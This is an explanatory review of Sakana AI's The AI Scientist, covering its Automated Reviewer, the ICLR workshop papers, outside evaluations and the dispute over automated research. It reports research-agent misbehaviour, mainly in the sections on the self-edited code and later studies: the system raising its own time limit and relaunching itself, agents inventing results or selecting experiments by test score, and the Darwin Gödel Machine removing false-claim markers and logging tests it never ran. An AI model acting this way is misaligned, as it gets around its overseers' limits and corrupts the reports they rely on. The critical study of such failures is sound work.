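The leniency was partly a choice. In a smaller trial, the team added an instruction to reject papers when uncertain. Wrongful acceptances fell from 45% to 18%, about the human level, while balanced accuracy barely changed, from 0.72 to 0.73. The team saw no meaningful improvement and kept the original prompt.

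The human figures also come from different papers. In 2021 NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees, and the human row shows how well one committee predicted the other's decisions. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact, but say that no better one exists. The accepted ICLR papers were also revised final versions, while the rejected ones were original submissions, so part of the Automated Reviewer's score may have come from recognising polish.

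### Newer models and more computing

The team then used the Automated Reviewer to compare versions of The AI Scientist built on models released between 2023 and mid-2025. Scores rose with the model's release date, which accounted for about half of the variation (R² = 0.517). Papers from the newest models came close to the level the team considers borderline for a workshop, a smaller meeting attached to a conference, with a lower bar for acceptance. Increasing the number of scripts the system could try in the last two stages from 4 to 32 also raised scores, but by less than about one point on a ten-point scale.

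The samples were small. Each point on the model chart is the average of three or six papers, which came from three ideas. In the computing experiment, each point is based on 30 scores, from five reviews of each of six papers. Repeated reviews of one paper reduce the noise in its score, but they don't show how another paper would have scored.

A bigger weakness is that all these scores came from the system's own reviewer, which the team had validated on papers written by people. A newer model might score higher because it does better research or because it writes more convincingly, and the chart doesn't show which. The denoising paper suggests that this matters, because an expert found real faults in it that the Automated Reviewer only partly noticed.

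The scores also depend on which reviewer gives them. At the 2024 launch, Sakana AI said its reviewer had judged some papers a "Weak Accept" (a score of 6) at a top conference. In the 2026 supplement, the highest score for papers from the same templates and models is 5, and the averages for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are around 3. Changing the reviewer seems to have affected the top score at least as much as the extra computing affected the average.

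It is still quite plausible that better models write better papers, and the models of late 2026 are far stronger than any on the chart. Blind human reviews of papers from old and new models would measure any gain much better.

### The ICLR workshop

The team got blind human reviews for three papers, which it submitted in early 2025 to an ICLR workshop called I Can't Believe It's Not Better. The workshop welcomes negative results. Its organisers, the ICLR leadership and UBC's ethics board had all agreed to this. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI system, but not which ones.

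People chose the three papers but did not edit them. The template-free version produced 161 ideas for the workshop, and the team picked three. The team then had the system make 30 attempts at the experiments, picked the best attempt for each idea, and chose among 37 write-ups. At each step it checked things like whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code really tested it and whether the figures displayed properly. The team points out that without this filtering the same papers would still have existed, but among many worse ones and at greater total cost. That is true, but someone would still have had to find them. Knowing which results deserve attention is a large part of research, and the team says the system lacks this judgement.

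One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average needed for acceptance and in the top 45% of submissions. According to Sakana AI's *AI Scientist ICLR2025 Workshop Experiment*, the second paper scored 3, 7 and 4, and the third scored 3, 3 and 3. The team withdrew all three, as it had planned from the start, because the field had not yet settled whether to publish such work. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the best one, but they never made a final decision, and Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that they could in theory have rejected it.

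The workshop accepted 70% of its papers, against 32% for the main ICLR conference. The team reviewed its three papers by the main conference's standards and found none good enough. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, Clune calls the system's papers "okay but not great" and puts the cost at around $140 each. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist who was not involved, says in the same article that a mediocre graduate student could also get one paper in three into such a workshop. Three papers are too few to measure the system's ability much more precisely. Even if each had a 70% chance of acceptance, the workshop would accept one or none about 22% of the time.

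The successful paper was about compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a network that has learned to evaluate short sums should be able to evaluate sums it has never seen. The AI Scientist added a training penalty for large changes in the network's internal representation from one symbol to the next. The penalty was meant to improve generalisation, but on arithmetic expressions it brought no significant improvement and sometimes made results worse.

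When the team examined the code behind the paper's negative result, it found that about 57% of the test expressions also appeared in the training data. A network could have answered those from memory, so the test was a poor measure of generalisation, and the paper's conclusion is much weaker than it looked. Reviewers of a four-page paper have little chance of finding such an error.

The reviews show other limits of the process. The paper didn't make clear which part of the network it penalised. The reviewer who gave it a 7 described the penalty as acting on the hidden state, the network's running memory, but the code applied it to the inputs' representations. One of the reviewers who gave it a 6 chose a low confidence rating, which on the review form means the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper. The paper also credited the LSTM, the network design it tested,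 to a 2016 textbook instead of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber.

The workshop test is quite good evidence that the system could write a paper that reviewers in the field, who didn't know a machine had written it, found good enough for a workshop. It is much weaker evidence that the system can produce reliable findings.

### What the makers claimed

In its 2024 launch post, Sakana AI announced "fully automatic scientific discovery" and a reviewer with "near-human accuracy", and described the flaws in the papers as occasional. In its post on the *Nature* paper, it wrote that the Automated Reviewer "matches human performance" and that the rise in scores with newer models was "a clear scaling law". In machine learning, that term usually means a formula that predicts performance from the amount of computing, data or parameters. Sakana's result is much looser, because it is a trend line through model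 release dates that leaves half of the variation in scores unexplained.

The same post gives the successful paper's scores but leaves out the two failed papers and the 70% acceptance rate. Sakana had been more open in March 2025, when it reported that only one of three papers succeeded and that none met its own standard for the main conference. UBC's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026) mentions only one submitted paper, which passed.

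In *Nature*, Lu and colleagues give the acceptance rate in the abstract and call the Automated Reviewer "comparable" to people. They too write of "the dawn of a new era". The version with the supplement describes the workshop paper as the first fully AI-generated one to pass peer review, but the *Nature* text calls it "an example". The Autoscience Institute says ICLR workshops accepted its system's papers earlier. Sakana's team replies that people wrote or edited parts of those papers. In July, *The AI Scientist* (2026), from the Vector Institute in Toronto, where Clune also works, again called Sakana's workshop paper "the first instance".

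The accounts differ most on the system's faults. Sakana's 2026 post says that it "occasionally" produces naive or underdeveloped ideas. The *Nature* paper lists such ideas among the common failures, along with incorrect implementations, weak methods, duplicated figures and invented or inaccurate citations. The supplement adds several more:

- Separate runs often produce very similar ideas, and the literature search can miss earlier work on them.
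- Comparisons are often unfair, for instance because one network is larger or trains for longer.
- In language-modelling experiments, the code sometimes leaks the text that the model is supposed to predict, which produces impressive but false scores.
- The system sometimes invents results or experimental details.
- It had few safeguards against running harmful code, and it sometimes edited its own code to get round time limits.

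Yamada and colleagues advise against taking the papers' scientific content at face value and suggest that researchers treat the papers as hints to follow up. They mention one idea from the system that closely resembled a later study by a human team, published in a physics journal. The human team carried out the idea better. The case shows that the system can produce an idea worth pursuing, but it is a single match among several hundred ideas, and the makers noticed it only after the human team had done the work.

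## Independent tests, the self-edited code and the dispute over automated research

The first thorough outside test of The AI Scientist was in a field for which Sakana had not prepared it. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) asked the template-based version for ways to cut the energy use of recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They had expected a prompt to be enough, but the system also needed a template. Baumgart, a third-year undergraduate, spent about 15 hours writing one that trained a simple algorithm on a public collection of film ratings. The team used GPT-4o as the language model and supplied two starting ideas, to which the system added ten.

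The system labelled all 12 ideas as novel, but at least four were known techniques. These included the team's own two ideas and micro-batching, which trains a model on very small portions of data at a time. Beel and colleagues blame the novelty check, which searches a database of papers by keyword and does little to compare the ideas themselves.

Five of the 12 experiments then failed because the coding assistant, Aider, could not fix its own errors. Lu and colleagues reported that about half of the ideas that passed the novelty check in Sakana's 2024 runs with GPT-4o also failed at this stage.

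One of the experiments that did run tested e-fold cross-validation, one of the team's two starting ideas. Researchers often judge a model by k-fold cross-validation. They split the data into, say, ten parts, train the model ten times, hold back a different part for testing each time and average the scores. E-fold saves energy by choosing a smaller number of parts as it goes. It changes how the model is measured, so it cannot make the model better. The AI Scientist planned to try two, three, four and five parts, but its code kept the number at two, and it never reran ordinary k-fold for comparison. E-fold then appeared to perform better than k-fold, which is impossible. Aider had four more rounds to correct the code, but the code's length did not change in any of them. The paper also failed to cite existing studies of e-fold cross-validation, even though the database lists them under that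 name.

Four of the seven finished papers contained wrong or invented numbers. Four, not all of them the same papers, had missing figures, repeated sections or placeholders such as "Conclusions Here". One paper cited a fall in training time from 116 seconds to 115 as evidence that its algorithm saved energy, although memory use had gone up.

The system's own reviewer rejected all seven papers but missed their worst errors. It also rejected nine of ten papers written by people, although conferences had accepted five of the ten. At the error rates in Sakana's test of the 2024 reviewer, it would reject at least nine of ten such papers less than 2% of the time. In the *Nature* figures, the current reviewer had the opposite bias and accepted about half of the bad papers. The reviewer's strictness evidently depends a lot on the language model, the prompt and the papers, so anyone using it in a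 new field would need to test it there first.

Beel and colleagues were still impressed by the speed and cost. The seven papers cost $42 in OpenAI fees, or $6 each, and each took about 3.5 hours of human work. They estimated that a student would need 20 to 40 hours for a paper of similar quality, and an experienced researcher 10 to 20. The time comparison is fair for a paper of that quality, but anyone who needed correct numbers would also have to spend time checking the code. They compared the results to the work of an "unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline", but called the system a significant leap forward.

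The study used one dataset, one template and one language model, which was not the best available to the system even in 2024. It is a good record of how the system can fail, but its 12 ideas are too few to measure how often it fails.

### Later studies

*Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) compared both versions of the AI Scientist with two other research systems and with FARS, a commercial rival. All worked on the same 15 topics, and three language models scored the papers from 1 to 5. Gemini and Claude gave every Sakana paper a 1. GPT-5.4 gave the template-based version an average of 1.87 and the template-free version 1.67. FARS's averages were between 2.1 and 2.5.

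The comparison favoured FARS, which had written the research proposals itself and had 160 graphics chips for its experiments. Sakana's systems ran on GPT-4o, by then two years old. Each also produced three papers per proposal, which the researchers merged into one using a language model, so the judges did not score the papers as Sakana's systems had written them. Gemini and Claude agreed closely, mostly because both gave the lowest mark to nearly everything except the FARS papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the scores are reliable than Ravideshik and Kejriwal suggest. Because nearly all of Sakana's scores were the lowest possible, the study is also a poor guide to whether the template-free version improved on the older one.

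Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, learned more by examining the steps that produced the papers. They invented a task that no language model could have seen in training, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. For example, a rule might accept only strings with exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. They gave the task to the template-free version and to another system, Agent Laboratory. In one test they flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, which limited an honest method to a score of about 80% or 70%. A higher score would suggest that the system had looked at the test answers, but neither system had. Both sometimes used only part of the data, or made up data, without mentioning it in the paper.

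A more serious fault was that both systems could see the test scores when choosing which experiments to report, and they favoured experiments with high test scores even when those experiments had done badly on the training or validation data. If a system tries 20 equally good variants of a method, one will score a few points higher on the test by chance, and a system that chooses by test score will report that variant as an improvement.

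Such a fault is very hard to detect from the finished paper alone. When Luo and colleagues had a language model look for such faults, it was right 51% of the time with only the paper, about the same as chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code as well. Sakana's own team found the overlapping test data in its successful workshop paper only when they read the code.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for earlier work that matched 50 machine-written proposals and papers. Ten of these were papers from the template-based version that Sakana had chosen to showcase. In 12 of the 50 cases, including three of Sakana's ten, an expert found that all or much of the method came from up to three earlier papers without credit, and the researchers who wrote those papers agreed. The experts did not examine any papers by people, so there is no human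 rate for comparison, but the confirmed cases are still fairly solid. Gupta and Pruthi call them plagiarism, a word that usually implies that the writer knew the source. A language model may reproduce a method from its training data with no record of where it came from, so someone has to search the literature again to give credit.

Newer language models would probably get many of the failed experiments to run, but they may be slower to fix wrong explanations. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, ran 28 trials with newer coding agents, mostly Claude Opus 4.6, though not with Sakana's system. The agents had to find a way to distinguish muons from electrons by when their light reached a simulated detector. In seven trials the agent got a result that looked right but defended it with physics that its own data contradicted, or claimed that it held in conditions it had not tested. Three agents, for example,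 used a measure that separated the particles well at 10 metres but not at all at 25.

All five agents that Eulig gave a good formula used it correctly. Another agent rejected a false hint in its instructions because the data contradicted it, but then made three claims about its method that were contradicted by its own tables. The test covered only one physics problem, so the 25% rate may not hold elsewhere. Still, these agents were clearly better at carrying out a given analysis than at explaining one they had chosen.

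### The self-edited code

The 2024 paper also described runs in which The AI Scientist interfered with the limits on its own experiments. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes these runs among 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised their makers. Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, who helped build The AI Scientist, also co-wrote this collection. The two accounts differ most on the sandbox, a closed-off environment that stops a program from affecting anything outside it.

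| | Lu and colleagues, 2024 | Dharna and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | "minimal direct sandboxing" | "a controlled sandbox" |
| Time limit | After running out of time, the system tried to extend the limit | It changed the limit from two hours to four |
| Relaunch | The code kept starting new copies of itself until a person stepped in | The script called itself endlessly and crashed |
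| Other problems | Nearly a terabyte of saved files; imports of unfamiliar software libraries | – |

On the alarmed reading, the system worked against its makers' control. In a retelling of the episode, its makers describe "sneaky ways" of running code for longer and wonder what a more devious agent might try. Dharna and colleagues argue that exploiting the laboratory's infrastructure may be easier for a system under pressure to produce results than doing the research honestly.

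A less alarming interpretation is also possible. Aider's task after a time-out was to get the experiment working. Raising the limit is the most obvious fix, and programmers routinely do it on their own machines. The relaunch and the terabyte of files look more like ordinary bugs than a plan, since neither benefited the system. Moody (2026) takes seriously other incidents in which agents escaped their sandboxes, but objects to calling agents "rogue" because the word treats them as people and obscures the real issues.

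The less alarming explanation of why the AI Scientist changed its time limit fits the evidence better. Neither account mentions an instruction to leave the limit alone, or any attempt to hide the change. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a stronger case for alarm, because it removed the markers used to detect false claims despite explicit instructions not to. But whatever the reason for the edit, a time limit that a program can change is a poor safeguard, and the remedy is to enforce it from outside, where the agent's code cannot reach it.

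The sandbox matters because it affects who was at fault. If there was hardly any sandbox, the system had little to break out of, and the story is mainly about a careless set-up. The retelling makes it a story about the system's ingenuity. Both accounts could be true if the team had isolated the computers but put few restrictions in the code itself. That is a strained reading of the 2024 paper, though, because the paper advises others to run the system in a container with restricted internet access and storage. It also credits the "lack of guardrails" with a benefit, since the system noticed that the team had forgotten to create a folder and created it. The 2024 paper is also the account closer to the events. The change is surprising in a collection whose authors set out to verify their anecdotes.

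### The dispute over automated research

Lu and colleagues, who made the AI Scientist, raised one of the main objections in 2024. They warned that cheap machine-written papers could overwhelm peer review, and they asked researchers to label any paper or review that was largely the work of AI. Luo and colleagues expect some people to submit such papers under their own names instead, to pad their CVs. At $6 a paper, it would cost about $260 to produce 43 papers, the number the ICLR workshop had under review, but people would still need hours to review them.

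*Nature*'s editors raised further worries in an editorial published with the 2026 paper and reprinted in the Gambian newspaper The Point as *AI scientists are changing research- institutions!* (2026). They fear that software could p-hack, or rerun an analysis until something looks significant, at a scale no person could manage. The selection by test score that Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah found is a version of this. The editors published the paper anyway because people can't judge the effects of such systems without knowing how they work. They add that peer review made Sakana's team tone down its claims about automating the whole process, since people had helped filter the results.

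Beel and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both recommend that journals require the logs and code along with the paper. The test with logs and code is decent evidence that this would help. It would work only if ordinary software wrote the logs, because the language model in the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes wrote records of tests it had never run.

The disagreement about jobs is partly about which scientists would be affected. The makers wrote in 2024 that scientists would move on to more ambitious problems, which is plausible for someone who already runs a laboratory. The *Nature* editors ask what will happen to early-career researchers if machines do the tasks they learn from, and how employers should count machine-assisted papers when hiring. The comparison with a rushed undergraduate supports their concern to some extent, because students learn by doing this kind of routine work. Beel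 and colleagues are more optimistic. They oppose publishing fully machine-written papers for now, but they think young researchers who ignore AI tools will fall behind those who use them.

The two sides also disagree about the value of the work. The editors wrote in spring 2026 that the results of automated research had been "limited and rarely innovative so far", and they cited a Tsinghua University study in which AI made researchers more productive but narrowed the range of topics they studied. That judgement was soon out of date, as by August Dharna and colleagues reported that AI systems had autonomously solved important open problems. Most of these were in mathematics, where, unlike in experimental machine learning, a proof can settle whether a result is correct.

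The most serious safety worry is that a later system could cause harm through physical experiments. Lu and colleagues imagined one with access to a "cloud lab", where robots carry out biology experiments to order. If told to find interesting new materials, it might make a dangerous virus or poison before anyone could intervene. The AI Scientist only runs code, but the team admitted that they had barely restricted it.

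### The Recursive Self-Improvement Lab

In June 2026, Sakana AI founded the Recursive Self-Improvement Lab to build a loop in which models designed for agents power The AI Scientist, and The AI Scientist designs better models. The lab's earlier projects include Digital Red Queen, a collaboration with MIT in which language models write programs that compete in the old programming game Core War. Sakana AI presents the project as groundwork for agents that find, exploit and patch security flaws.

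The company admits several failures from its first two years of this work, including changes that pass benchmarks and then fail in use, evolutionary searches that drift away from the conditions they were designed for, and "agents that find shortcuts around the constraints they were given". It is franker here than it was in its launch posts for The AI Scientist.

Sakana's safeguards are less specific. According to Riethmüller, in *AIs that program themselves*, the company promises to publish openly, including negative results, and to build verifiable safety mechanisms into its self-improvement loops. It matters who verifies them, because Sakana had also described the AI CUDA Engineer's faulty kernels as verified.

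Sakana also argues that self-improvement need not take enormous computing power, so countries such as Japan could build advanced AI without the largest data centres. Riethmüller doubts that this would cancel out the big companies' advantage. The doubt is reasonable, because if Sakana publishes an efficient method, the big companies can use it too and run it on far more chips. Wider access would also carry a safety risk, since more groups would be running loops that can go wrong in the ways Sakana describes. The Decoder's *Sakana AI bets AI that improves itself* contrasts Sakana's optimism with Anthropic's position. Anthropic also expects benefits, but it warns that AI could come to drive its own development faster than institutions can react, and has suggested that a global pause may be worth considering.

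By late 2026 there was some evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in a year as they would have in two at the earlier pace, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) is sceptical, pointing out that Anthropic had commissioned the report, had redacted the evidence METR found most useful and was about to list its shares. These are good reasons to make more of the evidence public, but they don't show that the estimate is wrong, and METR had seen evidence that outsiders could not. The estimate also concerns a company with vast computing power and many engineers supervising the work, so it offers little support for Sakana's claim that a small budget would be enough.
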